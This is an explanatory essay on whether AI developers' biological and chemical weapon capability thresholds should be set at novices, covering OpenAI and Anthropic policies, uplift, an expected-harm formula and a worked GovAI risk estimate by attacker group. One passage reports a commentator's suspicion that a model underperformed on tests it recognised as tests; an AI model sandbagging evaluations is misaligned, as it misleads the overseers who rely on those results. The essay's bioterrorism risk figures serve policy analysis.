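# Should weapons thresholds for AI be set at novices? The argument from the number of possible attackers

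## What a weapons threshold is, and what it means to set it at novices

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that set *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Each policy covers a handful of dangerous abilities, including helping with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, calls its policy the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies set their lowest threshold for these weapons at the ability to help people with little training. One argument for doing so is that such people vastly outnumber trained biologists, so a small increase in each one's chance of success might add more expected deaths than a large increase for a few specialists.

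Judging that argument takes some care over words, because "novice", "expert" and even "help" mean slightly different things in different documents.

### What crossing a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each area of risk, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in biology and chemistry, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model to outsiders, and must keep the model under tighter security while developing it. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At Critical, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it plans no release, and it has promised to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

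A model rated Critical can still be released. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first finding at that level, which was for cybersecurity, not biology. OpenAI then released the model with stronger safeguards.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of safeguards that it was planning in October 2024: limits on who gets access, classifiers (AI models that screen questions and answers in real time), slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to jailbreaks, the tricks that get round a model's refusals. According to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, an announcement from the same month, a model needed this higher standard of protection, called ASL-3, once it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to create or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic rewrote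 the policy in February 2026 and now also publishes Risk Reports, in which it quantifies the risk across all its deployed models.

A threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not it would refuse to do it. For example, in October 2026 OpenAI began offering a biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, to approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights (the learned parameters) as the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training. But it refused 9.4% of the questions on a test of biological risk knowledge, while GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. To estimate what a model could do if it didn't refuse, OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% on this measure, above the 80% that OpenAI takes as an indication of High.

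GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the marks for High on three of four such tests, and OpenAI rates it High. The tests don't directly measure a novice making a weapon, and OpenAI cautions that they cover specific abilities, not the whole capacity to cause harm. Deciding that a model has "reached" a threshold is therefore a judgement, and companies sometimes make it early, so a High rating may mean only that the company preferred to be careful. In the *GPT-5* system card (the safety report that comes with a new model), OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the model as High. It conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, in a sentence preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

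### How the thresholds read

In biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High level if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI measures this assistance against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background".

A model reaches Critical if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new agent in the class that the US Centers for Disease Control rank as most dangerous. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention".

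This is the text of version 2, from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was coming, so the wording may change. OpenAI was still grading its models as High or Critical in November.

Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, with CB short for chemical and biological. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, a model has the CB-1 capability if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). An older edition used the same phrase about backgrounds, but it also covered radiological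 and nuclear weapons and did not require potentially catastrophic damage.

CB-2 is the threshold for producing *novel* chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic revised it in version 3.3 of the policy, effective 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 are similar, but CB-1 is more demanding on its face. High covers only creating the threat, while CB-1 also covers deploying it and adds a condition about scale. Neither text gives the share of novices who would have to succeed before the assistance counts as "meaningful", which could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. ailabwatch complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the capability the High threshold describes is unclear.

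Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a study for the research institute GovAI, proposes a more exact threshold that a randomised trial could test. An AI system would reach it by enabling an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

### Why the comparison with existing tools

The word "counterfactual" in OpenAI's definition means that the threshold depends on *uplift*, the rise in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. Suppose that one novice in a hundred could complete some task with textbooks and a search engine, and three in a hundred could if they also had the model. The uplift is two percentage points. The novice who would have succeeded anyway is part of the *baseline risk*, the expected harm without the model,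 and only the other two contribute to the *added risk*. Without this comparison, a model would cross the threshold by providing information already available in any university library.

OpenAI applies the same test to whole categories of risk. It tracks a category only if the harm is "net new", meaning that with existing tools it would be impossible at that scale, for that kind of attacker, or at that cost.

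OpenAI's baseline is fixed at the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If a company instead compared each model with the one before it, a long run of small improvements might never cross the threshold, however large their total. But a fixed baseline gives little indication of how much danger a particular release adds when people already have last year's models. Experiments on uplift commonly use ordinary internet access as the baseline, so their results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's threshold.

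### Who counts as a novice

The simplest way to sort people is by laboratory training. A *novice* is a person without specialist laboratory training. An *expert* has advanced, hands-on training in the relevant science, such as a PhD in laboratory biology. A *state programme* is a government-run weapons effort with its own scientists, budget and facilities.

In both of the companies' documents, the novice already has some technical education. Righetti's study helps to show how much that education matters. He estimates that, without further help from AI, about 20% of biology PhDs who work in a "wet lab" (one that handles actual biological material) could synthesise a virus in a laboratory setting, compared with about 1% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree and about 0.1% of everyone else. These figures are one researcher's judgements, not measurements, but the gaps between the groups are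 big enough to be useful in difficult cases.

A science graduate who has never worked in a laboratory is a novice by training, and fits Anthropic's example exactly. OpenAI's definition covers them if their degree counts as "relevant", which a biology degree surely does and a computing degree perhaps does not. On Righetti's figures, this graduate is still ten times as likely to succeed as a person with no scientific education, so "novice" covers people with very different chances of success. A model that could enable the graduate to succeed might not help the layperson at all.

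Someone with a PhD in one field can still be a novice in another. A synthetic chemist may be an expert on chemical weapons and a novice with viruses, and a physicist is a novice with both. Righetti's top group requires wet-lab biology, so the physicist would be grouped with the STEM graduates. That probably understates the physicist's ability a little, because years of research teach a person to read technical papers and notice wrong answers, and both skills should help in getting something out of an AI model. OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't settle how to classify such people, because it refers to "an expert" without defining the term.

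A small team with one trained member is harder to classify. Analysts often count such a team as a *lone wolf*, which here means one person or a group of at most five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In laboratory work the team is as good as its best-trained member, so it makes sense to class it as expert. But Righetti distinguishes an AI system that coaches people in the laboratory from one that helps them plan an attack, because laboratory work and planning are separate barriers. A trained biologist may be a complete beginner at planning, so the same team can be expert at one step and novice at another. Anthropic's phrase "groups with basic technical backgrounds" leaves unclear which label should apply to such a team.

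Unlike novices, state programmes already employ people who know how to do the laboratory work, so basic coaching offers them little. A model could instead help them work faster or do something new. In March 2025 Anthropic added a separate threshold for models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". Its present upper threshold is named after the weapon rather than the user.

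### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Both reach High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Neither has reached Critical in that category, though both have in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two biological levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it is "beginning to prepare" for crossing the Critical level in biology.

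The evidence on how close Astra is to the Critical threshold is mixed. OpenAI gave two experts in pandemic science a version of the model without its safeguards and asked them to draw out dangerous ideas. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the outside biosecurity group SecureBio, found mixed changes since earlier models and no distinct step up in biology. Thezvi notes that Sequitur Research, another outside evaluator, found large improvements. He doubts that the models belong at Critical but is not confident, partly because he suspects that Astra scored below its real ability on tests it could recognise as tests.

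*CB Threat Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, had "likely crossed" CB-1. That assessment predates the May revision of the policy and does not settle the rating of later models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Still, both companies have already built models that they treat as over the novice threshold, or probably over it.

### More attackers, or worse attacks

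Jonas Sandbrink drew the distinction underlying these two-level schemes in a 2023 paper, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*. AI can lower the barriers to misuse, so that more people can do what specialists already can, or raise the ceiling of harm, so that the most capable people can do something worse than anyone has done before. Sandbrink linked lower barriers mainly to language models, the technology behind chatbots, and a higher ceiling mainly to biological design tools, which are AI systems specialised in designing things like proteins. He also expected the two kinds of tool to converge, and OpenAI's Critical threshold now covers the possibility that a general-purpose model could raise the ceiling.

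OpenAI uses the same split to explain why each level matters. At High, the danger is a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known agents by people outside governments, and at Critical it is a new agent that could kill millions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for regulators, makes a similar distinction for cyberattacks, between lowering the barriers to entry and increasing the potential impact.

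*Risky Business*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI saw two main ways to misuse its earlier ChatGPT Agent, "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement". Novice uplift may lead to more attacks, but expert enhancement does not always lead to worse ones, because an expert can receive two kinds of help. A model might help a trained virologist produce a known virus faster or more reliably, which raises the expert's chance of success but leaves the worst possible outcome unchanged. Or it might help the same virologist find or design something new, which could also raise the number of deaths from a successful attack. Righetti separates these by treating "Virus Discovery" as a different capability from laboratory coaching.

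None of the thresholds clearly covers help for experts with known weapons. High and CB-1 refer to people with basic backgrounds, CB-2 refers to novel weapons, and OpenAI's Critical level refers to experts only where the threat is novel. In practice, such help tends to be treated as evidence about novices. For example, one reason for judging that Mythos Preview had likely crossed CB-1 was that its information "saves even experts substantial time". Information that helps an expert may well help a novice too, but this isn't certain, because the expert already has the hands-on skill to act on it.

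Novices could also get novel weapons from AI. In the exercise that Turner describes, the two scientists kept their prompts minimal to imitate an attacker "lacking specialized knowledge" who is looking for dangerous ideas. A model that did well in this exercise would offer a novice the kind of weapon that OpenAI's Critical threshold associates with experts.

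## The argument, premise by premise

### The formula

The deaths to expect each year from one group of people, such as everyone with an undergraduate science degree, depend on four numbers:

- the *actor pool*, which is everyone in the group who has the means to attempt an attack, whether or not they want to
- the *intent rate*, the share of that pool that would make a serious attempt in a given year
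- the *success rate*, the chance that a person who makes a serious attempt produces the weapon and can use it
- the *severity*, the deaths expected if an attack succeeds

Multiplying the four gives the group's expected harm, and adding up the groups gives the total:

> expected harm = the sum, over all groups, of pool size × intent rate × success rate × severity

Suppose a pool contains ten million people, and one in a million of them makes a serious attempt each year, giving ten attempts a year. If 1% of attempts succeed and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. Roughly one attack would succeed per decade, and in most years nobody would be killed. If an AI model raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to 300 deaths a year, of which 100 are the baseline risk and 200 are the added risk.

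The success rate in the formula is the rate among people who actually try, who may be quite unlike the average member of their group. A trial that recruits patient, well-paid volunteers could therefore overstate it. Severity is also an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. If 999 of 1,000 successful attacks killed ten people each and the other killed ten million, the severity would be about 10,000 deaths, even though no attack killed close to that number.

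### When novices add more risk than experts

Suppose that a model changes only the success rate. The risk that it adds through any group is then the pool size × the intent rate × the severity × the *rise* in the success rate. Help to novices adds more risk than help to experts if this product is larger for novices. Rearranged, the condition is:

> (rise for novices ÷ rise for experts) > (expert pool × expert intent × expert severity) ÷ (novice pool × novice intent × novice severity)

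If there are 1,000 novices for every expert, and the two groups have the same intent rate and severity, the right-hand side is one in a thousand. A model that raises an expert's chance of success by ten percentage points would add as much risk through novices as through experts if it raised a novice's chance by 0.01 points. If novices' attacks were one-tenth as deadly, it would have to raise a novice's chance by 0.1 points.

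A model could also change the other factors. People who would never have bothered might try once a plan looked feasible, which would raise the intent rate. A model's help could also add risk without changing the success rate, by increasing the maximum harm an attack could do. Accounting for that risk requires comparing success rate × severity with and without the model.

### Why the rise must be in percentage points

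People often describe uplift as a multiple. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, one of the main statements of the argument from numbers, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that by mid-2025 AI models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several areas relevant to biological weapons. But we can't work out how many more attacks would succeed from a multiple unless we also know how many would succeed without AI.

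Tripling everyone's chance of success adds far more successes in groups that start with a higher chance. Righetti estimates that 20% of wet-lab PhDs, 1% of STEM graduates and 0.1% of everyone else could synthesise a virus. Tripling those figures would give 60%, 3% and 0.3%. If each group made 1,000 attempts, PhDs would have 400 more successes, STEM graduates 20 more and everyone else two more.

A group's added risk equals its baseline risk multiplied by (m − 1), where m is the multiple by which the model raises the group's success rate. If m is the same for everyone, each group's share of the added risk equals its share of the baseline risk, so novices would contribute most of the added risk only if they already contributed most of the risk before AI. For novices' share to rise, the model has to multiply their success rate by more than it multiplies experts'.

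That could easily happen, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A PhD who starts at 20% can improve fivefold at most, while a layperson who starts at 0.1% could in principle improve a thousandfold. Amodei worries about a future model "essentially making everyone a PhD virologist". On Righetti's figures, such a model would raise the layperson's chance from 0.1% to 20% and might not raise the PhD's at all.

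### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Novices far outnumber experts.
2. The intent rate among novices is not so much lower than among experts that it cancels the difference in numbers.
3. AI raises the novices' success rate materially.
4. Successful attacks by novices would be about as severe as successful attacks by experts.
5. So most of the added risk comes from novices.
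6. So the first capability threshold belongs at novices.

Hardly anyone would dispute that novices outnumber experts, although the number that matters is the pool of possible attackers, not the whole population. The claim about intent only compares the two groups, so novices don't have to be especially murderous. If they outnumber experts by 1,000 to one, they could be 100 times less likely to intend an attack and still make ten times as many attempts. Amodei expects novices to be more likely than experts to intend one, because he thinks skill and motive rarely coincide.

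The word "materially" in the claim about success rates obscures a comparison between novices and experts. A rise of one percentage point for novices might be alarming on its own, but whether it accounts for *most* of the added risk depends on how much the same model helps experts. Measuring only the novices' gain can show that they add a lot of risk, but not that they add more than anyone else.

The premises can also compensate for one another, because only their product matters. Novices' attacks could be much less severe and the conclusion would still follow, as long as the difference in numbers was large enough. But errors multiply too. If the ratios for intent, success and severity could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, enough to cancel a very large difference in numbers.

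Even if most of the added risk comes from novices, the argument needs another premise to conclude that the first threshold belongs at novices. The formula estimates how much harm a model would add if its developer released it without safeguards, whereas a threshold determines when the safeguards begin. Two people could agree that novices account for nine-tenths of the added risk and still disagree about the threshold, because one of them expects models to become useful to experts a year before they become useful to novices and wants safeguards in place by then. They might also disagree about whether anyone can reliably measure help to novices, or whether the safeguards that stop a novice would stop an expert.

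### A toy version

The simplest numerical version of the argument uses round numbers for the United States. Suppose that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people if given the opportunity, and that this share doesn't vary with training. There would then be 300 such people among 300 million Americans. The expected number among 200,000 biology PhDs would be only 0.2, so there is roughly a one-in-five chance that the group includes even one.

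The ratio of 300 to 0.2 is 1,500, so the model has to add 1,500 times as much expected harm per expert as per novice for the two groups' totals to be equal. Since the toy version gives both groups the same intent rate, the factor of 1,500 has to come from the severity of the attacks and the rise in their success rate. For example, the model might raise an expert's chance of success by 50 times as many percentage points as a novice's, and the expert's attack might kill 30 times as many people.

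*How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that most of the biosecurity experts interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. It adds that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than a random untrained person who wants to cause harm. That is surely true, but it compares one person with one person, and the argument from numbers already allows for it, so the disagreement is smaller than it can look. For experts to pose as much total risk as novices, the postdoc would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as the untrained person. On Righetti's figures, a wet-lab PhD is about 200 times as likely to succeed as a layperson. If a model multiplied both of their chances by the same amount, the two groups' risks would be equal only if experts' attacks also killed 7.5 times as many people.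 That is far from impossible, so even in the toy version of the argument, novices don't pose overwhelmingly more risk than experts.

The toy version also makes assumptions that favor the argument. Its 300 million people include children and adults without the money or space for a laboratory. One in a million is the share of people who would want to do it, and the share who would make a serious attempt in any one year must be smaller. The ratio of 1,500 doesn't change if the same share follows through in both groups. The figure of 200,000 biologists is at least plausible, since Transformer reports that the US produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year.

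A more serious problem is that the toy version counts everyone without a biology PhD as a novice, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds describe novices with a basic technical background. Most of the people it counts therefore fall outside the thresholds. If only one American in ten had that background, the ratio would fall from 1,500 to 150.

### The chance of at least one attack

The argument also comes in a slightly different form, which concerns the chance that *anyone* attacks. If each of N people has a probability p of carrying out an attack, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a million:

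| People able to attack (N) | Expected number of attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

An attack that is very unlikely when 10,000 people are capable of it becomes more likely than not when a million are, even though no individual has become more dangerous.

The chance of at least one attack grows almost in proportion to the pool while the pool is small, then flattens out. Going from one million people to ten million adds only 37 percentage points to that chance, even though the expected number of attacks rises from one to ten. For a catastrophe that could happen only once, such as the end of civilisation, the chance of at least one attack is the right measure. For attacks that could recur and might each kill a few thousand people, the expected number, which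 the formula for expected harm uses, is better.

The probability p has to be the chance that a person both attempts an attack and succeeds. If one person in a million makes an attempt and 1% of attempts succeed, the chance of at least one attempt among a million people is about 63%, but the chance of at least one successful attack is about 1%.

The assumption that people decide independently is doubtful too. Amodei points out that serial killers and mass shooters have tended to copy earlier ones, and biological attacks might cluster in the same way. For a given average number of attacks, clustering raises both the chance of none in a particular period and the chance of several.

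### Who has made the argument

John Sotos, a physician, gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2018), while trying to explain why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. In his model, E is the number of "entities" (individuals, groups or states) able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that each one does so in a given year. The chance that civilisation survives y years is (1 − P)^(E × y), because there are E × y separate occasions on which an entity might act.

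When P is small, civilisation has a 50% chance of ending within about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Its average lifetime is always less than 1 ÷ (E × P) years. Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia with their nuclear arsenals, and he fears biotechnology could raise it to thousands or millions.

If a million people could each end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that one of them had done it would reach 50% after about 700 years. Ten thousand people with a yearly chance of one in ten million give the same answer, because only the product of E and P matters. So the model supports the argument from numbers only if P falls more slowly than E rises as the technology spreads, which is the premise about intent again.

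Sotos generalised a 2013 model by Cooper, in which a population of ten billion grows by 2% a year and each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing an agent that would kill about half of everyone alive. The average time to extinction in Cooper's model was 8,000 years. That seems surprisingly long, since one would expect a thousand attacks in the first year, but presumably each attack also kills many of the people who might have carried out the next.

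In Sotos's basic model, every attack succeeds and ends civilisation, so success rate and severity don't vary. A person is either counted in E or not, and an AI model that helped people build weapons would add them to E. Sotos suggests dividing the population into groups, each with its own E and P, and adding up the results. The sum is close to the formula for expected harm, with success and severity held at their maximum.

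However, Sotos had experienced researchers in mind, not novices. To estimate how large E might become, he counted people who had published scientific articles on genetic techniques and found almost 180,000 with five or more publications between 2008 and 2015. The group of biology PhDs in the toy version is about the same size, but contributes only 0.2 of a person. If all the researchers Sotos counted could end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, civilisation would have a 50% chance of ending within about four years. So a small pool is reassuring only if its members are unlikely to succeed or unable to do extreme damage.

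The philosopher Toby Ord extended the argument to people with less training in *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, an edited extract from his book *The Precipice*. He describes how only a handful of the world's best biologists can reproduce a biotechnology breakthrough at first, then people with PhDs in the field, and eventually millions of people with undergraduate-level biology. As the pool of people with access to a technique grows, he writes, "so does the chance it contains someone with malign intent".

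This describes in words the chance of at least one attacker, and it predates today's AI models. The millions of people Ord counts have some background in biology, and he includes only those with the "talent, training, resources and patience" to reproduce the technique. His pool is therefore much narrower than the general public and closer to the novices in the companies' thresholds.

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that Ord relies too heavily on this. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad 2023) criticises Ord's estimate that engineered pandemics have a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. Ord asks what will happen once the group of capable people is large enough to include a murderous cult, and Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments". He wants evidence that the spread of biotechnology will soon give such people the means to cause a catastrophe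 on that scale, and he finds none in Ord's discussion.

The objection is partly right. A larger pool is more likely to contain a would-be killer, but we can't infer from this how much more likely, and the chance could grow a thousandfold and still be tiny. However, a threshold at novices doesn't depend on a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe. OpenAI's policy is concerned with thousands of deaths, which is a far lower bar. Thorstad's criticism still applies in one respect, because someone has to show that the wider pool would be able to succeed, and counting people can't show that.

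Amodei applies the argument directly to AI, and to almost the whole population. He fears that there may be a large number of malicious but otherwise average people, and that if they had an easy way to kill millions, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Even if the motive is extremely rare, he writes, "it only has to materialize once". He says he would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes possible, but he worries about the risk added up across millions of people and a few years.

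In a footnote, Amodei explains why he worries about small actors here but about large ones when the risk is a seizure of power. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so the strongest actor is the most dangerous. But if destruction is much easier to cause than to prevent, the problem becomes "defending against the most numerous threats". This is a reason to count attackers, but it applies only where a weak actor can do enormous damage, so it relies on the premise about severity. Amodei also concedes that AI may enable experts to cause destruction on a larger scale than before, but he doesn't estimate whether this effect would be greater than that of adding more possible attackers.

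### Whether the companies give this reason

OpenAI's definition of its High threshold and Anthropic's definition of its lower threshold describe the person, the weapon and the kind of help. They don't mention the number of novices, let alone give it as a reason for starting with novices.

OpenAI's explanation of the High level comes close to the argument when it refers to a greater "likelihood and frequency" of attacks. In the formula, the frequency of successful attacks is pool size × intent rate × success rate. It would rise if more people were capable of an attack, but also if the few who already try succeeded more often, and the phrase fits both. OpenAI also commits to evaluating how likely severe harm is in practice, using threat models that account for its safeguards. An estimate of how many people might attempt an attack would belong in that evaluation. OpenAI's *Preparing for future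 AI capabilities in biology*, which announced that the company expected its models to reach High, mentions people with "minimal expertise" and "highly skilled actors" in the same sentence, without ranking them.

Amodei's essay shows that the head of one of these companies accepts the argument, but the essay isn't company policy. He says Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because of the company's measurements of uplift. He cites the number of possible attackers as a reason to care about uplift, but he doesn't use it to work out how much uplift should trigger the protections.

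Applying the formula to OpenAI's High threshold also requires knowing what share of novices the model enables. The threshold doesn't specify this share, which ailabwatch notes could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. In the toy version, with equal intent and severity, enabling an extra 0.01% of novices adds as much risk as raising the experts' success rate by 15 percentage points. Enabling all novices would add more risk than any amount of help to experts could.

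## A worked estimate of who adds the risk

The toy version used the same intent rate for every American and did not specify how much an AI model would help each group. In his GovAI study, Righetti estimates every factor for three groups of people, both with and without help from a capable AI system. His headline results combine the three groups, but his central values are enough to calculate each group's share of the risk.

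The estimate covers only one kind of attack, in which a lone wolf engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads. The anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 would not count.

### The six parameters

Righetti multiplies six numbers for each group:

- **Actors:** the people in the group who could afford to equip a laboratory
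- **Laboratory success rate:** the share of them who could synthesise a known virus in a working laboratory, with no interference from the police
- **Operational success rate:** the share of those people who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside a controlled setting, including avoiding detection
- **Radicalisation rate:** the share who would spend at least a month in a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon
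- **Escalation:** the chance that a released virus goes on to kill at least 10,000 people
- **Damages:** the deaths to expect from an epidemic that gets that far

These parameters fit the four-factor formula. The number of actors is the actor pool, and the radicalisation rate is the intent rate. The two success rates multiply to give the overall success rate, and the last two parameters multiply to give the severity.

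As given earlier, he puts laboratory success rates without further help from AI at 20% for wet-lab PhDs, 1% for STEM graduates and 0.1% for others. He based his operational success rates partly on past plots. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals seeking biological agents succeeded in only 10 of 48 cases. He settled on 65% for PhDs and 26% for the other two groups. These operational rates apply only to people who have already mastered the laboratory work, and so are probably more capable and determined than the rest of their group.

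His annual intent rates are 0.3 per million PhDs, 0.03 per million graduates and 0.01 per million others, so he assumes a trained biologist is ten times as likely as a graduate to make an attempt. These rates come from indirect evidence and are among the least certain numbers in the calculation.

He sets escalation at 20% and damages at 2.5 million deaths for all three groups, which makes the severity 500,000 deaths per successful attack. The 2.5 million comes from the history of natural epidemics and depends heavily on rare disasters. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but the range falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

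### How he counted the pools

Righetti started from American education statistics, because they are good, and scaled the results up to the world:

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans per year group | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
| Effective number of year groups | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share with enough money | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier from the US to the world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
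| Product (arithmetic) | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| His final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| His 90% interval | 40,000–400,000 | 10–40 million | 100–400 million |

There are about 45 year groups of working age, but he counts fewer for PhDs and graduates because such degrees used to be rarer. He also discounts older biologists whose training may be out of date. He adjusts for money in both directions, because educated people tend to be richer but terrorists tend to be young and poorer. He doesn't give full weight to the youth of terrorists, partly because the main suspect in the anthrax attacks was 55.

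The United States has about one twenty-fifth of the world's people but a much larger share of its scientists and wealth, so he multiplied the American figures by about four instead of 25. He then raised his figure for PhDs to 150,000 after checking it against unpublished estimates.

One reviewer saw no reason to exclude people over 65, and another pointed out that an attacker could take out a loan. Both corrections would enlarge every pool, so they would probably change the totals more than the ratios between the pools.

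On the final figures, there are 133 graduates and 1,333 others for each PhD, or nearly 1,500 novices per expert. The ratio is almost the same as in the toy version, although this pool is global and leaves out people who couldn't pay for a laboratory.

### What the AI system changes

The main scenario is a hypothetical AI system that passes two tests. The first is the randomised trial he proposes as a threshold, in which an extra 10% of STEM graduates succeed within three months. The control group has the internet and AI models about as good as the best of 2023, so the added risk is relative to those tools. In the second test, graduates use the system to write attack plans, which a panel of national security judges scores at an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study.

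Righetti uses these results to raise the graduates' laboratory success rate in his estimate from 1% to 11%. He assumes that a system this helpful would also double the PhDs' rate, from 20% to 40%, and raise everyone else's from 0.1% to 1%.

He leaves the operational success rates unchanged, although a system that is good at planning might be expected to raise them. He reasons that many of the newly capable people would be less able than those who could have done the laboratory work unaided, so they would make more operational mistakes. He assumes that the system's help with planning roughly offsets this.

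Finally, he doubles the intent rates of graduates and others, because more people might try if they knew their chances had improved. The PhDs' intent rate stays the same.

### The results

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations. Each one drew a value for every parameter from its range of uncertainty and multiplied the values together. The table gives his medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, and the medians of 11 reviewers who made their own estimates.

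| | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack, Righetti | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
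| Expected deaths per year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups with a low intent rate. Even with the AI system, there would be about one such epidemic per century.

He values the 12,000 added deaths per year at about $100 billion, and concludes that such a system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But his intervals are so wide that the chance of an epidemic with the system could be as low as his median estimate without it. Righetti also gives different figures in the abstract on GovAI's website, with a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths per year.

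The reviewers were six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. They expected a smaller increase in the number of potential attackers than he did. The median expert estimated 75,000 potential attackers without the system and 350,000 with it, a rise of less than fivefold.

The similarity of the other medians only modestly supports his figures, because the reviewers read his estimates in a draft before giving their own. The medians also don't show how widely the reviewers disagreed. For several parameters, some reviewers' 90% intervals didn't overlap. One reviewer wrote, "I don't see an AI solving the technical problems for a lone wolf actor."

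### The split by group

The split below is calculated from Righetti's central values, and he does not report it himself. For graduates without the AI system, for example, 20 million people × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people capable of an attack. Multiplying by an intent rate of 0.03 per million gives 0.0016 attacks per year, or a yearly probability of 0.16%. An "attack" here means the successful production and release of a virus, and about one in five would cause an epidemic.

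| | PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, before | 19,500 | 52,000 | 52,000 | 123,500 |
| Yearly attack probability, before | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.05% | 0.79% |
| Share of baseline risk | 74% | 20% | 7% | |
| Capable people, after | 39,000 | 572,000 | 520,000 | 1,131,000 |
| Yearly attack probability, after | 1.17% | 3.43% | 1.04% | 5.64% |
| Rise in percentage points | 0.59 | 3.28 | 0.99 | 4.85 |
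| Share of added risk | 12% | 68% | 20% | |

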